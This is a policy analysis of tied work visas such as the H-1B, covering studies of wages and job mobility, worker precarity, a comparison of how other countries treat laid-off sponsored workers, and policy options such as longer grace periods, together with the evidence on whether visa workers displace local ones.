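Wright also reports that job changes picked up again about a year after filing, and attributes this to the rule that lets workers change jobs once their final application has been pending for 180 days. But Wright says Indians wait seven years or more before they can file that application, so something else must explain why their job changes picked up. Gupta's smaller estimates are more convincing because they rely on a queue that appeared suddenly and affected some nationalities far more than others.

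Some figures cited in the political debate are much starker. American Compass, a conservative think tank, quotes Borjas's finding that 9.4% of H-1B workers change jobs in a year, while 20% to 25% of comparable Americans leave theirs. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because the American rate includes people who were laid off or stopped working. Hunt and Xie's comparison of voluntary moves among similar people is fairer, though it draws on older data.

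### How much pay do tied workers lose?

The best evidence comes from changes in pay when workers become permanent residents and can work for anyone. Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow (2011), in *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card*, used a 2003 survey of new US immigrants to compare pay changes for sponsored workers who got green cards with those of similar people. Wang (2021), in *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings*, estimated how much the same US workers lost while tied to a sponsor. Lan, in *The Effects of Green Cards on the Wages and Innovations*, studied Chinese PhDs at US universities who unexpectedly got green cards under a 1992 law.

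*The Labor Market Return to Permanent Residency* (Kroft, Norwich and colleagues, 2026) has the richest data. It links Canadian visa records to employer and pay records for about 200,000 temporary workers, most of whom could not easily leave the employer named on their permit. It compares workers who had just become permanent residents with similar workers who would do so later.

| Study | Workers | Estimated gain from being free to move |
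|---|---|---|
| Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow | Employer-sponsored immigrants in the US | $11,860 a year, or roughly 20% to 25% |
| Lan | Chinese PhDs in the US, four to eight years after graduating | 9% |
| Wang | Men on US temporary visas | About 5% |
| Kroft and colleagues | Temporary workers in Canada, after three years | 3.2% |

Campaigners tend to repeat the $11,860 figure, which is out of line with the other estimates. Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow had fewer than 863 people in their main sample. An earlier version of the Canadian study also reported a larger gain, which Wright quotes as 5.7%, but Kroft and colleagues later found that they had overstated earnings in years when people changed jobs. A New Zealand study they cite, by Townsend and Allan (2025), found that looser restrictions led to more job changes but no increase in earnings.

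Kroft and colleagues found that after getting permanent residence, workers became 21.7 percentage points more likely to change jobs in a given year. They moved to firms that paid everyone about 3.2% more, which accounts for the whole average increase in their pay. Those who changed industry gained 12.9%, while those who stayed in the same one gained nothing. Tied workers in Canada therefore seem to have earned less mainly because they were stuck at low-paying firms, rather than because good firms underpaid them.

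That may not hold for software. Restaurant and hotel workers made up 37% of the Canadian programme, while a programmer at Microsoft already works at a high-paying firm and has less to gain by moving. For an engineer at a large technology company, slower promotion is probably the bigger loss.

Investors seem to think that employers gain a good deal. Gupta found that in the ten days after the 2005 announcement, companies with Indian and Chinese staff gained an extra $28.7 billion in stock returns. That is $104,000 per Indian or Chinese employee, or about 15% of a year's pay for each extra year in the queue. The gain reflects what shareholders expected companies to save, including on recruitment, and other news may have moved technology shares in those ten days. In *Skilled Labor Mobility and Firm Value*, Mo Shen found that when green card rules loosened, skilled workers' wages rose and their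 employers' value fell.

If Wang's estimate applied to an H-1B worker in computing on the median salary of $125,000, that worker would lose about $6,000 a year, or more than $70,000 over a twelve-year wait for a green card, not counting losses from layoffs. None of these studies measured how the fear of a layoff affects pay, so the loss could be larger in a weak market.

#### The gap between visa holders and Americans

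He and Ozimek (2026) dispute Borjas's estimate that H-1B workers earn 15% less than comparable Americans. They argue that errors in his data inflated the gap, which they put at about 5%. They found that older H-1B workers earn less than similar natives and younger ones earn more. *Are College Graduate Immigrants on Work Visas Cheaper than Natives* (2021) reports that more studies have found a wage premium for visa workers than a wage penalty.

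Even if the premium is real, it doesn't show that the tie is harmless. Employers pay to sponsor people they particularly want, and such a person could earn more than the average American colleague but less than she would if free to move. The age pattern that He and Ozimek found fits a pay loss that grows over years in the green card queue, but it would also appear if the best-paid visa holders got green cards sooner and dropped out of the H-1B figures.

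### Programmers for hire

Payroll records don't show what workers put up with to keep a sponsor. Sociologists use the term precarity for insecurity of work, income or legal status that weakens a worker's ability to refuse, complain or leave. *Migration, Immigration Controls and the Fashioning of Precarious Workers* (Bridget Anderson, 2010) is the best-known account of the idea. Writing about Britain, Anderson argued that immigration controls, which governments present as a way to regulate how many workers come in, also create workers who are uncertain about their future and easier for employers to control.

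Time is an important part of that control. In an earlier working paper, Anderson (2007) argued that researchers should look at how long people stay in a job and how their status changes, and noted that migrants also use the rules to their own advantage. The programmers who waited for a visa renewal before quitting used the rules this way.

Xiang Biao studied agencies that hire out Indian programmers to other companies, doing much of his fieldwork in Hyderabad and Sydney. In *Global Body Shopping*, he described chains of agents who each took a share of the programmer's hourly rate, while the programmer carried most of the risk when there was no work. According to Depew and colleagues, Indian IT workers in the United States told Payal Banerjee in interviews that they felt "bound" and "tied down". Many wanted jobs with the American companies where their agency had placed them, but those companies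 preferred to keep buying labour from contractors, which they could stop doing at any time. Visa rules were therefore only part of the problem, because even a programmer who was legally free to move needed a company willing to employ her directly.

Foreign graduates face a similar choice. Liang, in *Immigration Regulations as Frame of Reference*, interviewed people on OPT to find out why many take temporary agency work. They gave up job security because agency work kept them within the visa rules. With fewer entry-level jobs and only 90 days of unemployment allowed in the first year, more graduates will probably do the same.

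Interviews like these are good at showing why workers act as they do. A researcher with only payroll data might conclude that a programmer who stayed four years was content, but in an interview he can explain that he wanted to leave and was afraid to. Interviews cannot show how common his experience is. Researchers often find people through friends and community groups, those with a grievance may be keener to talk, and people who have left the country are harder to find. Interviews also cannot separate the effect of the visa from the effect of working for a bad contractor unless the researcher also talks to citizens at the same firm.

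### Families

A tied visa often leaves a whole family dependent on one job. In *The Opportunity Trap*, the sociologist Pallavi Banerjee compared Indian families in the United States in which the husband worked in technology with families in which the wife was a nurse. In both, the other spouse had come on a dependent visa and usually couldn't work. Many had left careers, and Banerjee found that losing that work strained marriages and damaged the dependants' sense of who they were. Since 2015 some dependent spouses have been able to get work permits.

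A layoff is much worse for an H-1B worker whose spouse has no work permit. If two citizens earn the same and one is laid off, the couple loses half its income. A couple living on one H-1B salary loses all its income, and the spouse can't take a job to cover the rent.

Immigration status also seems to affect whether people marry. *The Value of a Green Card in the U.S. Marriage Market* (Bansak, Dziadula and Zavodny, 2023) found that the share of Chinese immigrants who were married rose after they became automatically eligible for a green card. Some may have been putting off marriage until they knew where they would live, and others may have become more attractive partners because a green card holder can sponsor a spouse.

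None of the studies of pay and job changes described above measured health, debt, housing or schooling. The likely effects follow from how the rules work, and their size is unknown:

- **Health:** Many American families get health insurance through an employer. A layoff can end it, or leave the family paying the full premium, just as they lose their income.
- **Housing:** A family that has to leave after 60 days may be in the middle of a year's lease, or have to sell a house quickly.
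- **Debt:** Someone who borrowed to pay for an American master's degree would struggle to repay the loan on an Indian salary.
- **Schooling:** The engineer in the earlier example, whose grace period ended on 27 October, would have had to take his children out of school about two months into the year.

The queue also affects children whose parents never lose a job, because children generally stop counting as dependants at 21. A girl who was ten when her father joined a twelve-year queue would turn 21 before he reached the front, and would then need her own visa. A long interruption in his career or a return to India could prevent her from finishing school in the country where she grew up.

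### Do findings about low-wage migrants apply to engineers?

Much of the research on precarity concerns people in far worse jobs than software. *Hyper-precarious lives*, by Lewis, Dwyer and colleagues, is about migrants at the bottom of the labour market, some of them in forced labour. An engineer earning $125,000 is not a forced labourer, because she can save, hire a lawyer and, in a good job market, find another sponsor.

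In Canada, low-skilled workers gained more from permanent residence than high-skilled ones, both in earnings and in freedom to change jobs. Drewianka and Chi (2014) estimated that green cards raised the earnings of Mexican-born men in the United States by about 30%, several times Wang's figure for skilled men. Applying that 30% to software engineers would greatly overstate how much a tied visa lowers their pay.

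Competition between employers probably explains part of the difference. A programmer in Seattle can choose among many companies, while a seasonal farm worker may have only a few possible employers nearby. But not all H-1B workers have that choice. *Monopsony power and guest worker programs* (Gibbons, Greenman and colleagues, 2019) measured how far a few employers dominated each local occupation under H-1B and two visas for lower-paid seasonal work. Many visa workers were in markets concentrated enough to concern US merger regulators, and wages were generally lower in more concentrated markets.

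People are reluctant to complain about or leave an employer who controls their right to stay, and this is the finding that carries over best. It applies most clearly to programmers at small contractors, some of whom went unpaid between projects after the dot-com crash. Engineers at large companies have less reason to fear unpaid wages, but they can have more to lose by leaving than seasonal workers whose visas offer no route to a green card. An engineer eight years into a twelve-year wait for a green card may accept a poor raise and a bad manager because starting again somewhere else seems worse.

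Engineers are protected mostly by other companies wanting to hire them, and AI could weaken that demand. Depew and colleagues found that low pay no longer drove programmers to quit once unemployment was high enough. If AI reduces hiring for ordinary software jobs, sponsors could likewise pay engineers less without losing them, even if immigration law doesn't change and unemployment stays low in the rest of the economy.

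## How do other countries treat sponsored workers who lose their jobs?

Australia and the European Union give laid-off sponsored workers more time than the United States, which allows up to 60 days. Australia also lets them work for anyone while they look for a new sponsor. The United Kingdom allows 60 days too, and the count starts later than in the United States, but workers there can't begin a new job until the government grants a new visa. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how well a country protects these workers.

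The entries below for Canada, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan describe the rules as they stood in 2025.

| Place | How long the worker can stay | What starts the clock | Work in the meantime | Unemployment benefit | Permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (Skilled Worker visa) | Normally 60 days | The Home Office serves its decision | None, apart from a notice period | Means-tested benefits closed | Five years, with a 2025 plan for ten |
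| EU (Blue Card) | Three months in total, six after two years | The job ends | Only a new highly qualified job | Same terms as citizens | Usually five years |
| EU (single permit) | Three months in total, six after more than two years | The job ends | Only a new job that meets the permit's conditions | Same terms as citizens after six months' work | Usually five years |
| Canada | Until the work permit expires | No separate clock | Only after applying for a new permit | Possible for workers who have paid in and are available for work | Can apply after one year of skilled work, without a sponsor |
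| Australia | 180 days at a time, 365 in total | Work for the sponsor stops | Any job | None | Two years, with an employer's nomination |
| Singapore | About 30 days | The employer cancels the work pass | None | None | No fixed time |
| UAE | Up to six months, depending on the worker's category | Cancellation of the residence permit | None without a new work permit | Compulsory insurance, for up to three months | No ordinary route |
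| Japan | Three months, or longer with a good reason | Work stops | A new job of the same kind | Open to workers who have paid in | Ten years, or one to three for people with high scores in a points test |

### When the clock starts

A British employer has 10 working days to report that a sponsored job has ended, according to Richmond Chambers, a firm of immigration barristers. The Home Office, the interior ministry, then decides whether to cut short the worker's permission to stay. Under its guidance for caseworkers, *Suitability* (2025), a worker who is not at fault should normally get 60 days from the day the Home Office serves the decision.

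If the employer takes two weeks to report the layoff and the Home Office takes another four to send its letter, the worker has 102 days in all. Under the earlier search model, with a 70-day median search and 14 days of paperwork, the worker has a 58% chance of finding a sponsor in time, compared with 37% under the American 60-day limit.

Sponsored workers in Britain can't count on that extra time. In 2023 the law firm Kingsley Napley learned through a freedom of information request that the Home Office had almost stopped sending these letters (Houchill, 2023, *Curtains for curtailment?*). By 2026 the Home Office was acting faster and the gap was shrinking, according to *I lost my job on a Skilled Worker visa*, a guide from the legal directory Chambers and Partners. The Home Office can therefore shorten the time workers actually have to find a new job without changing any rule. It can also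 serve the decision by placing it on the worker's online file, so the 60 days can start before the worker has read it.

Caseworkers can allow longer, for example if the worker is pregnant or seriously ill, or has a child who is sick or at an important stage of school. They can also end permission immediately, and normally do when a worker stops turning up and the sponsor can't reach them. The family's permission usually ends on the same day as the worker's.

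In Australia, a sponsored worker's time limit starts when they stop working for the sponsor. This requires no official decision, so workers know from the first day how long they have. An employer can report that a worker has left, but only the government can cancel the visa, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Work restrictions*. In Singapore, the employer sets the start date by cancelling the worker's pass.

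The rules also differ for someone who loses a second job, which will matter more if AI keeps layoffs high for years. The Australian Government's *Migration Amendment (Work Related Visa Conditions) Regulations 2024* (2024) allows 365 days without sponsored work over the life of a visa, so an engineer who used the full 180 days twice would have five left. The European limits are also totals. A Blue Card holder who took two months to find a job in her first year would have one month left if she lost that job before reaching two years on the card. The American rule is more generous on this point, because each new approval brings a new grace period.

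### How soon a new job can begin

A long stay helps little if the worker spends most of it waiting for a permit. For example, a hypothetical country might allow 180 days but require a new permit before they run out, and take 120 days to issue it. The worker would have to get an offer in the first 60 days, which has a 45% chance in the search model. A second hypothetical country might allow only 90 days but let the worker start as soon as the new employer files, which takes a week. The chance of getting an offer in time would be 56%, and the worker would be paid within a week of the offer instead of after four months.

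#### Europe

The Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers in 25 EU countries, is close to the second case. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU, a government can delay a change of employer for at most 30 days, and only during the holder's first 12 months of work. After that, it can ask to be told about the new job but can't delay the move. An engineer laid off in her third year would have six months to search and could start work the day after signing a contract. In the model, with no time lost to paperwork, her chance of success is 84%.

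The new job must still require high qualifications and meet a national salary threshold, normally 1 to 1.6 times the country's average salary. The European Commission's *EU Blue Card* (2025) notes that professional experience can replace a degree in information technology, which helps self-taught programmers. During the first 12 months, a government can also refuse the move if someone in the local workforce could fill the vacancy. The directive gives high unemployment as an example of when to make that check, so newcomers are least protected when jobs are scarce.

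A broader group of non-EU workers holds single permits, which combine permission to live and work in a country. The European Union revised its Single Permit Directive in 2024 and gave governments until 21 May 2026 to put the changes into national law. They must now let permit holders change employer, but they can attach conditions:

- They can make a worker stay with the first employer for up to six months, except where that employer has seriously broken the terms of the job.
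- They can check, at any time during the permit, whether local workers are available for the new job.
- They can suspend the change for 45 days while they make their checks, or 60 in exceptional cases.

The directive also lets workers who find a new employer within the permitted time stay until the authorities finish their checks, even if the three or six months run out first. Workers get three extra months if the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe they suffered particularly exploitative conditions.

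These rights don't cover all foreign programmers in Europe. The directive excludes staff whom a multinational transfers from an office abroad and workers posted temporarily to another country, two arrangements that suit IT services firms. An engineer whom an Indian company sends to its German office could do the same work as a single permit holder in that office but have none of these rights to move to a new employer.

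#### The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan

A laid-off sponsored worker in Britain can't start any new job until the Home Office grants a new visa, and starting early could lead to removal and a ban on returning, according to Chambers and Partners' *What happens if you lose your Skilled Worker job in the UK*. Britain has no equivalent of H-1B portability, which lets a worker start a new job once the new employer files a petition. A sponsored worker in Britain may have more time than an H-1B worker to find a sponsor but go longer without pay after finding one.

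Canada allows the longest stay for workers whose permits were issued recently. An engineer laid off with 14 months left on his permit can stay for all 14, but the permit names one employer, so he needs a new permit to work for another. Some new employers must first show the government that hiring him won't harm Canadian workers. Under a temporary policy dating from 2020, he could ask to start the new job while officials considered his application. Without that policy, he could lose a job offer because the employer wouldn't wait, even with more than a year left on his permit.

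In Japan, an engineer's status covers a type of work and doesn't name an employer. He has to notify the immigration authorities within 14 days of leaving a job and of starting another, but he needs no new permission if the work is of the same kind. The government can revoke his status after three months without such work unless he has a good reason, which can include a genuine job search. Three months is only half of Australia's 180 days, but he doesn't have to find a sponsor in the American sense.

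#### Australia

Australia lets laid-off sponsored workers earn money while they wait. They can work for any employer in any industry during the 180 days, according to the Migrant Justice Institute, a research and campaigning body. In Sydney, the laid-off engineer in the Texas example could lawfully drive for a delivery app, or start at a software company straight away and have it sponsor him later.

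A sponsored engineer who loses his job in Australia has 180 days, and he needs a company to sponsor him by the end of them. Jobs and Skills Australia's *2025 Skills in Demand (SID) Report* (2026) sets out the terms of the main visa. The occupation must be on a government list, unless the job pays at least A$141,210 (the figure from July 2025) or falls under a special labour agreement. Software engineers received many of these visas, but the agency no longer rated them as being in national shortage in 2025. If the government took them off the list, an engineer on A$120,000 would still have 180 days but might find that only an employer with a labour agreement could sponsor him.

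### Living without a salary

The European rules do the most to replace lost pay. Blue Card holders have the same social security rights as citizens, including unemployment insurance. Single permit holders have these rights too once they have worked for six months and registered as unemployed. Each country sets the benefit amount and how long workers must have paid in to qualify. Single permit holders who are out of work for more than three months may have to prove that they can live without social assistance, the means-tested support for people with no other income.

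A Blue Card holder's spouse can also take any job without a waiting period, unlike many H-1B spouses. A second salary could help a family more than another month of permission to stay.

Sponsored workers who lose their jobs in Australia get no unemployment benefit, but they can support themselves by taking other jobs. Foreigners in the UAE, who make up most of its workforce, pay into a compulsory insurance scheme that covers 60% of basic salary for up to three months after a layoff. Singapore offers neither benefits nor permission to work, so a laid-off engineer has to live on savings for about 30 days and then normally has to leave.

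### Permanent residence and the rules that have tightened

A short wait for permanent residence can protect people better than a long grace period. Australia's recent reforms cut the wait for sponsored workers from three years with the same employer to two years in the same occupation, so a layoff no longer restarts it. But an employer still has to nominate the worker. The Immigration Advice and Rights Centre, a legal centre in New South Wales, reported in its submission to parliament, *Inquiry into the value of skilled migration to Australia* (2026), that employers use the promise of nomination to keep workers in bad jobs, then withdraw it shortly before the visa expires.

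Canada lets many skilled workers apply for permanent residence without an employer's sponsorship. An engineer with a year of Canadian work experience can apply in her own name, though the government ranks her against other applicants and may not select her.

Several governments have tightened these rules since the start of 2025:

- **United Kingdom:** The government announced in May 2025 that it would double the usual wait for settlement, the British form of permanent residence, from five years to ten. Under the version it put out for consultation that November, people who had earned more than £50,270 a year for the previous three years would still qualify after five. A layoff could cost an engineer that concession. If she earned £60,000 and went three months without pay, her income for the year would be £45,000.
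- **Australia:** Since 29 November 2025, only work for an approved sponsor counts towards the two years, as the immigration lawyer Taylor (2025) explained in *Skilled Visa Reform*. Months spent driving for a delivery app don't count. Work for a new software company during the 180 days may count, if the company was already an approved sponsor and later nominates the worker.
- **Canada:** The government set targets for temporary arrivals for the first time in its 2025 immigration plan, in order to reduce the number of temporary residents.

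Britain also raised the general minimum salary for new Skilled Worker visas from £38,700 to £41,700 in July 2025, which leaves lower-paid staff such as junior testers with fewer possible new sponsors.

The political scientist Emily Foley traced a similar turn in Australia through government documents from 2022 to 2025. Flinders University's *Migration reforms at a crossroads* (2026) summarises her finding that the Labor government first expanded migrants' rights, then made a "sharp retrenchment" as voters became more worried about migration and housing. The 180-day rule stayed in place. In 2016 an earlier government had cut the limit from 90 days to 60. The economic think tank CEDA objected that the change would make workers more vulnerable and give employers more power over them.

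### Have the Australian and European reforms worked?

No published evaluation shows whether Australia's 180-day rule reduced exploitation or led more sponsored workers to change jobs. The best available figures come from the Immigration Advice and Rights Centre, which advised 266 temporary visa holders who reported exploitation between July 2024 and December 2025.

| Outcome of the advice | Workers |
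|---|---|
| Could use the new right to leave their sponsor | 48 |
| Eligible for a new visa to stay and pursue a claim against the employer | 62 |
| Eligible for protection from visa cancellation after reporting exploitation | 31 |
| No way to remain in Australia | 121 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The 48 are 18% of the total, but the share among sponsored workers must be higher, because the centre's clients include many students and recent graduates, whom the 180-day rule doesn't cover. The figures count people who could use the rule and don't show how many found a better employer. They come from an organisation that campaigns for these reforms, and cover only people who sought legal help.

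Legal permission to leave an employer may not be enough. The Migrant Workers Centre's *Qualitative Outcomes of the Workplace Justice Visa* (2025) studied Australia's new visa for people pursuing claims against employers and found that their ability to keep going depended on money and support the visa didn't provide. Wright and Clibborn (2024), in *Fixing a Broken System?*, argue that Australia should also require employers to invest in training and offer competitive pay before they can sponsor anyone.

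Official Australian data are more informative about pay. The minimum salary for sponsored workers stayed at A$53,900 for ten years, and in 2022–23 the most common salary on new visas was almost exactly that amount. When the government raised the minimum to A$70,000 in July 2023, salaries moved up towards the new figure. Jobs and Skills Australia concluded that the separate rule requiring employers to pay the market rate may not always have been enough. This is good evidence that a higher minimum raises the lowest salaries, but the increase came a year before the 180-day rule, so it isn't evidence of that rule's effects.

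Counting job changes wouldn't answer the question either. The number of main holders of these visas in Australia rose 29% in 2025, to 112,640, according to the Department of Home Affairs, so job changes would probably have risen under the old rule too. The closest evidence is still Townsend and Allan's New Zealand study, which found more job changes but not higher pay.

There is even less evidence from Europe, because many governments are late in adopting the new single permit rules. In July 2026 the European Commission began legal action against 17 countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, for not reporting full adoption, according to *EU launches legal action against 17 member states over new single permit* (Delpero, 2026). A trade union official told Delpero that the delay showed the rules were not a top priority for governments.

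A country on that list may still have taken some action. EY's *Netherlands announces new timelines and increased flexibility for employers and international employees* (2026) described longer job-search periods and clear deadlines for changing employer there. Elsewhere, a worker might have to invoke the directive in court against a government that hasn't adopted it, which is hard to do in three months without a salary.

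The Commission's first report on the directive is due by May 2029. From June 2028, governments must send the Commission annual figures on how many single permits they issue, renew and withdraw, with the reasons. Those figures could show how many people lose a permit after a layoff, if governments record the reason in enough detail. The directive doesn't require them to count how many permit holders change employer.

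## Which policies would soften the blow, and what are the objections?

A longer grace period would probably help the largest number of laid-off visa holders. Engineers with years left in the green card queue would gain more from a work permit valid with any employer. The Trump administration is moving in the opposite direction, so neither change is likely before 2029. The main objection to both is that laid-off visa holders compete with local programmers for a shrinking number of jobs. Studies differ on how often visa workers displace local ones, and most cover years when the industry was growing.

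| Option | Who could enact it | What a laid-off engineer would gain | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period of 120 or 180 days | DHS or Congress | More time to find a sponsor | Local workers who want the same jobs |
| Longer paid notice | Congress, states or employers | More time, with pay | Employers |
| Unemployment insurance | States or Congress | Some income while searching | Employers, through unemployment tax |
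| Open work permit for people in the green card queue | DHS or Congress | The right to take any job | Sponsors, who would lose staff more easily |
| An end to the per-country limits | Congress | Fewer years at risk of a layoff | Applicants from other countries, who would wait longer |

### A longer grace period

DHS created the 60-day grace period by regulation and could extend it the same way. Congress could instead write a grace period into law, which a later administration couldn't remove by regulation. Either change would cost the Treasury very little.

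With 22,000 layoffs a year, the illustration used earlier, the search model gives these numbers of people finding a sponsor in time:

| Grace period | Median search of 70 days | Median search of 140 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 8,000 | 4,500 |
| 120 days | 14,300 | 9,000 |
| 180 days | 17,700 | 12,300 |

Most of the gain from a longer grace period comes from the first 60 extra days, and many families would run out of savings after that, so 120 days looks like a reasonable compromise.

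Extra time to find a job helps visa holders most when jobs are scarce, which is also when local programmers most need those jobs. Assuming a median search of 70 days, a 180-day period would help 9,700 people. If each of them took a job that a local worker would otherwise have got, the loss to local workers would equal about 5% of the job cuts that technology companies announced in the first eleven months of 2026. That would be a real loss, though some evidence suggests that one-for-one displacement is a pessimistic assumption.

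DHS also objects that permission to stay should end with the job that justified it. But Congress chose in 2000 to let H-1B workers change employers, and changing employers often involves a gap between jobs. A worker who found no new job within 120 days would still have to leave.

### Paid notice

Paid notice gives an engineer more time to search while still earning. Federal law requires 60 days' notice of most mass layoffs at larger companies, but New York and New Jersey require 90. An engineer who worked through all 90 days would have a 74% chance of finding a sponsor in time, compared with 37% for one dismissed without notice.

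But many companies send people home at once and pay the notice money as a lump sum, which doesn't delay the start of the grace period. Congress or a state could require employers to let each worker choose between the lump sum and staying on the payroll. Sixty days' pay at $125,000 a year is about $20,500, plus benefits. A company that already gives two months' severance would spend little more.

DHS could count paid leave as employment up to a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days. A clear rule would end the uncertainty about whether paid leave delays the start of the grace period. DHS could reasonably object that employers would be paying workers to do nothing so they can keep their status, but the limit could address that.

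### Unemployment insurance

Any state could count H-1B workers in the grace period as available for work, and Congress could require every state to do so.

Unemployment benefits would not give workers more time to find a job, but they would help with the rent. If a state paid $500 a week for the eight full weeks of the grace period, a worker would receive $4,000. Paying all 22,000 workers in the illustration would cost $88 million a year.

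The objection to paying unemployment benefits to laid-off H-1B workers is that unemployment insurance supports people who could accept a suitable job immediately, and H-1B workers can accept only jobs that come with sponsorship. But their employers paid unemployment tax on their wages, just as they did for citizens. Benefits would also do little to slow these workers' job searches, since they have to leave the country if they don't find a job.

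### An open work permit for people in the green card queue

DHS or Congress could give a work permit, valid with any employer, to everyone who has waited a set number of years with an approved green card petition. The permit would need to come with permission to stay. An engineer eight years into the queue who lost her job could then take another the next day, or drive for a delivery app while she looked for one.

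USCIS approved 76,490 second or later H-1B extensions in fiscal 2025. The number of people past the six-year limit would be about the same if each extension lasted one year, and closer to 230,000 if each lasted three. The permit could therefore cover a large part of the H-1B workforce.

The work permit would also have to be easy to renew. According to IANS's *Republican lawmakers urge end to H-1B after DHS scraps automatic work-permit extensions* (2026), a final rule of 14 October confirmed that many people who apply on time to renew their permits no longer get an automatic extension. An engineer could therefore lose her new job because USCIS was slow to process her renewal.

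Employers would object that they pay for the green card process and could lose the worker as soon as she got the permit. Some would stop sponsoring. But workers whose final green card application has been pending for 180 days can already move to a similar job, and employers still won 138,093 labour certifications in fiscal 2025. This evidence is weaker for Indians, who usually wait years before they can file that application, so their employers currently face much less risk of losing them.

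Critics also argue that DHS can't legally issue work permits to groups that Congress never named. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2024, when it upheld work permits for some H-4 spouses, but a permit on this scale would bring another lawsuit.

### The per-country limits

Only Congress can change the per-country limits on green cards. Indians hold about 91% of the approved petitions waiting in EB-2, the advanced-degree category. Without the limits, they could receive around 36,000 of the category's roughly 40,000 green cards a year until the backlog cleared, instead of about 2,800.

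Shorter green card queues would leave workers at risk for fewer years. If an engineer's wait fell from twelve years to six, and 5% of workers lost their jobs each year, her chance of at least one layoff before getting a green card would fall from 46% to about 26%.

Ending the per-country limits would not create any new green cards. Engineers from Brazil or Nigeria who now wait a short time would join the back of a long queue, and their employers would gain the same hold over them that employers now have over Indian workers. Supporters reply that two engineers who apply on the same day should wait equally long wherever they were born. In 2019 the House voted 365 to 65 for a bill to end the per-country limits on employment-based green cards. The Senate passed its own version in 2020, but the two chambers never agreed on a text.

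Congress could shorten the wait for all applicants by raising the annual cap on employment-based green cards, or by not counting spouses and children towards it. Opponents would object that this adds immigrants while the job market is shrinking. Many of the applicants already live and work in the United States, so at first the change would mostly move people from temporary to permanent status.

### What employers can do without a new law

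An employer can start the green card process in a worker's first year, which makes her more likely to keep her place in the queue after a layoff. An employer can also keep people on the payroll through their notice period, pay for an hour with an immigration lawyer, and give workers the pay slips and approval notices that their next sponsor will need. A company that wants to hire laid-off engineers can prepare its wage forms in advance so that it can file sooner.

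An employer that gave extra notice only to visa holders would risk a discrimination claim, especially after the Cognizant verdict. It can avoid this by offering everyone the same notice. A bigger problem is that the most vulnerable programmers work for small contractors, which are the least likely to adopt voluntary measures.

### The case for letting the programme shrink

Opponents of these measures argue that the H-1B was meant to let employers fill specialised jobs when they couldn't find enough workers. If AI does more of the programming, the need for foreign programmers falls, and a temporary programme should shrink too. They also argue that laid-off Americans and new graduates should have first claim on the remaining jobs, and that visa holders have no grounds for complaint because they accepted a status that depended on the job.

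The Trump administration uses the last of these arguments to justify ending the grace period, which DHS says "is not mandated by statute", IANS reported. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, said Congress did not create the programme "to displace qualified, hardworking Americans with cheaper, foreign labour", according to PTI's *US Bill Proposes 3-Year Pause On H-1B Visas, Codify $100,000 Fee* (2026). Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia wants to end both the H-1B and OPT. He compared 650,000 American computing graduates with 500,000 visa holders, but the second figure counts people hired over many years, so the comparison can't show whether visa holders replaced graduates.

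Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University, has argued for years that employers use the H-1B programme to hire cheaply rather than to fill shortages. He co-wrote the Economic Policy Institute's count of companies that cut staff while hiring H-1B workers. Borjas also cites a 2020 report by Hira and Daniel Costa that found that H-1B workers earned 20% to 40% less. Norman Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, spoke of a "broad consensus" that the programme holds down technology wages, in an article that the American Immigration Council's *H-1B visa limits hamper U.S. economy, study finds* reproduces. Economists now disagree about the size of the pay gap and whether it exists.

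The critics' strongest argument is about new arrivals. Up to 85,000 people can enter under the cap every year whether companies are hiring or dismissing programmers, and Congress could reasonably make that number fall when unemployment among programmers rises. But a laid-off engineer doesn't take up a new place under the cap, so Congress could cut the cap and lengthen the grace period in the same bill.

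Visa status was always conditional, but that objection is weaker for people in the green card queue. Congress has let H-1B workers seek permanent residence and extend their stay past six years while they wait for it. An engineer who has lived in Texas for eleven years under those rules isn't a temporary worker in any ordinary sense.

#### Do visa workers displace local ones?

Critics' best evidence is *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022), a study of visa lotteries. For fiscal 2006 and 2007, USCIS took petitions in order of arrival until it reached the cap, then held a lottery among those that arrived on the last day. Firms couldn't predict that day, so chance decided which of 2,750 firms got the workers they had asked for.

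The researchers counted how many more visas each firm won than its odds predicted. A firm that entered four workers at 25% odds could expect one visa, so if it won two, it had one extra by luck. They then compared the firms' tax records and patents.

Each extra visa reduced the number of other workers at the firm by about 1.5, though the data can't rule out a loss of one. Four other methods gave losses between 0.7 and 1.5. Firms that won visas didn't patent more. Their payroll per employee seemed to fall and their profits seemed to rise, but those results varied with the method. Some of the displaced workers may also have been foreigners.

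Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, reached a different answer with Census Bureau records for 20,000 firms. They used the lottery of April 2007, the first to cover every petition under the ordinary cap. There is no official list of the losers, so they inferred them from the wage forms that employers file before petitioning. (One of the five researchers works at Amazon, the largest H-1B sponsor, though the paper is separate from that job.)

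A win in the visa lottery raised a firm's total employment by 0.83 workers, and most of the increase was in jobs for people without degrees. Employment of US-born graduates rose by 0.1 workers per win, which is statistically no different from zero. A loss of more than about 0.1 is unlikely. Firms that won all their lotteries were 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than firms that lost all of them.

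Young US-born graduates who had been at a winning firm for some time did lose out. They earned 5% less than similar people at losing firms and were 3.6% more likely to leave. Young graduates who were newer to winning firms earned 4% to 5% more. Results for firms were similar in the 2020 lotteries, for which the researchers had the actual lists of winners and losers.

The two studies' results are closer than they look. Doran and colleagues found that each visa in the April 2007 lottery led to a loss of about 0.7 other workers, so total employment rose by about 0.3. They assumed that every approved visa added one H-1B worker. Mahajan and colleagues found that each lottery win added only about 0.3 foreign-born graduates, perhaps because some losing firms hired foreign staff by other routes. If a losing firm kept its chosen engineer on another immigration status, Doran and colleagues' method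 would count that engineer as a displaced worker.

Doran and colleagues had cleaner lottery data, while Mahajan and colleagues studied more typical H-1B employers and could identify US-born workers. On balance, displacement of US-born graduates is probably small at firms that are hiring, though some young employees do lose out.

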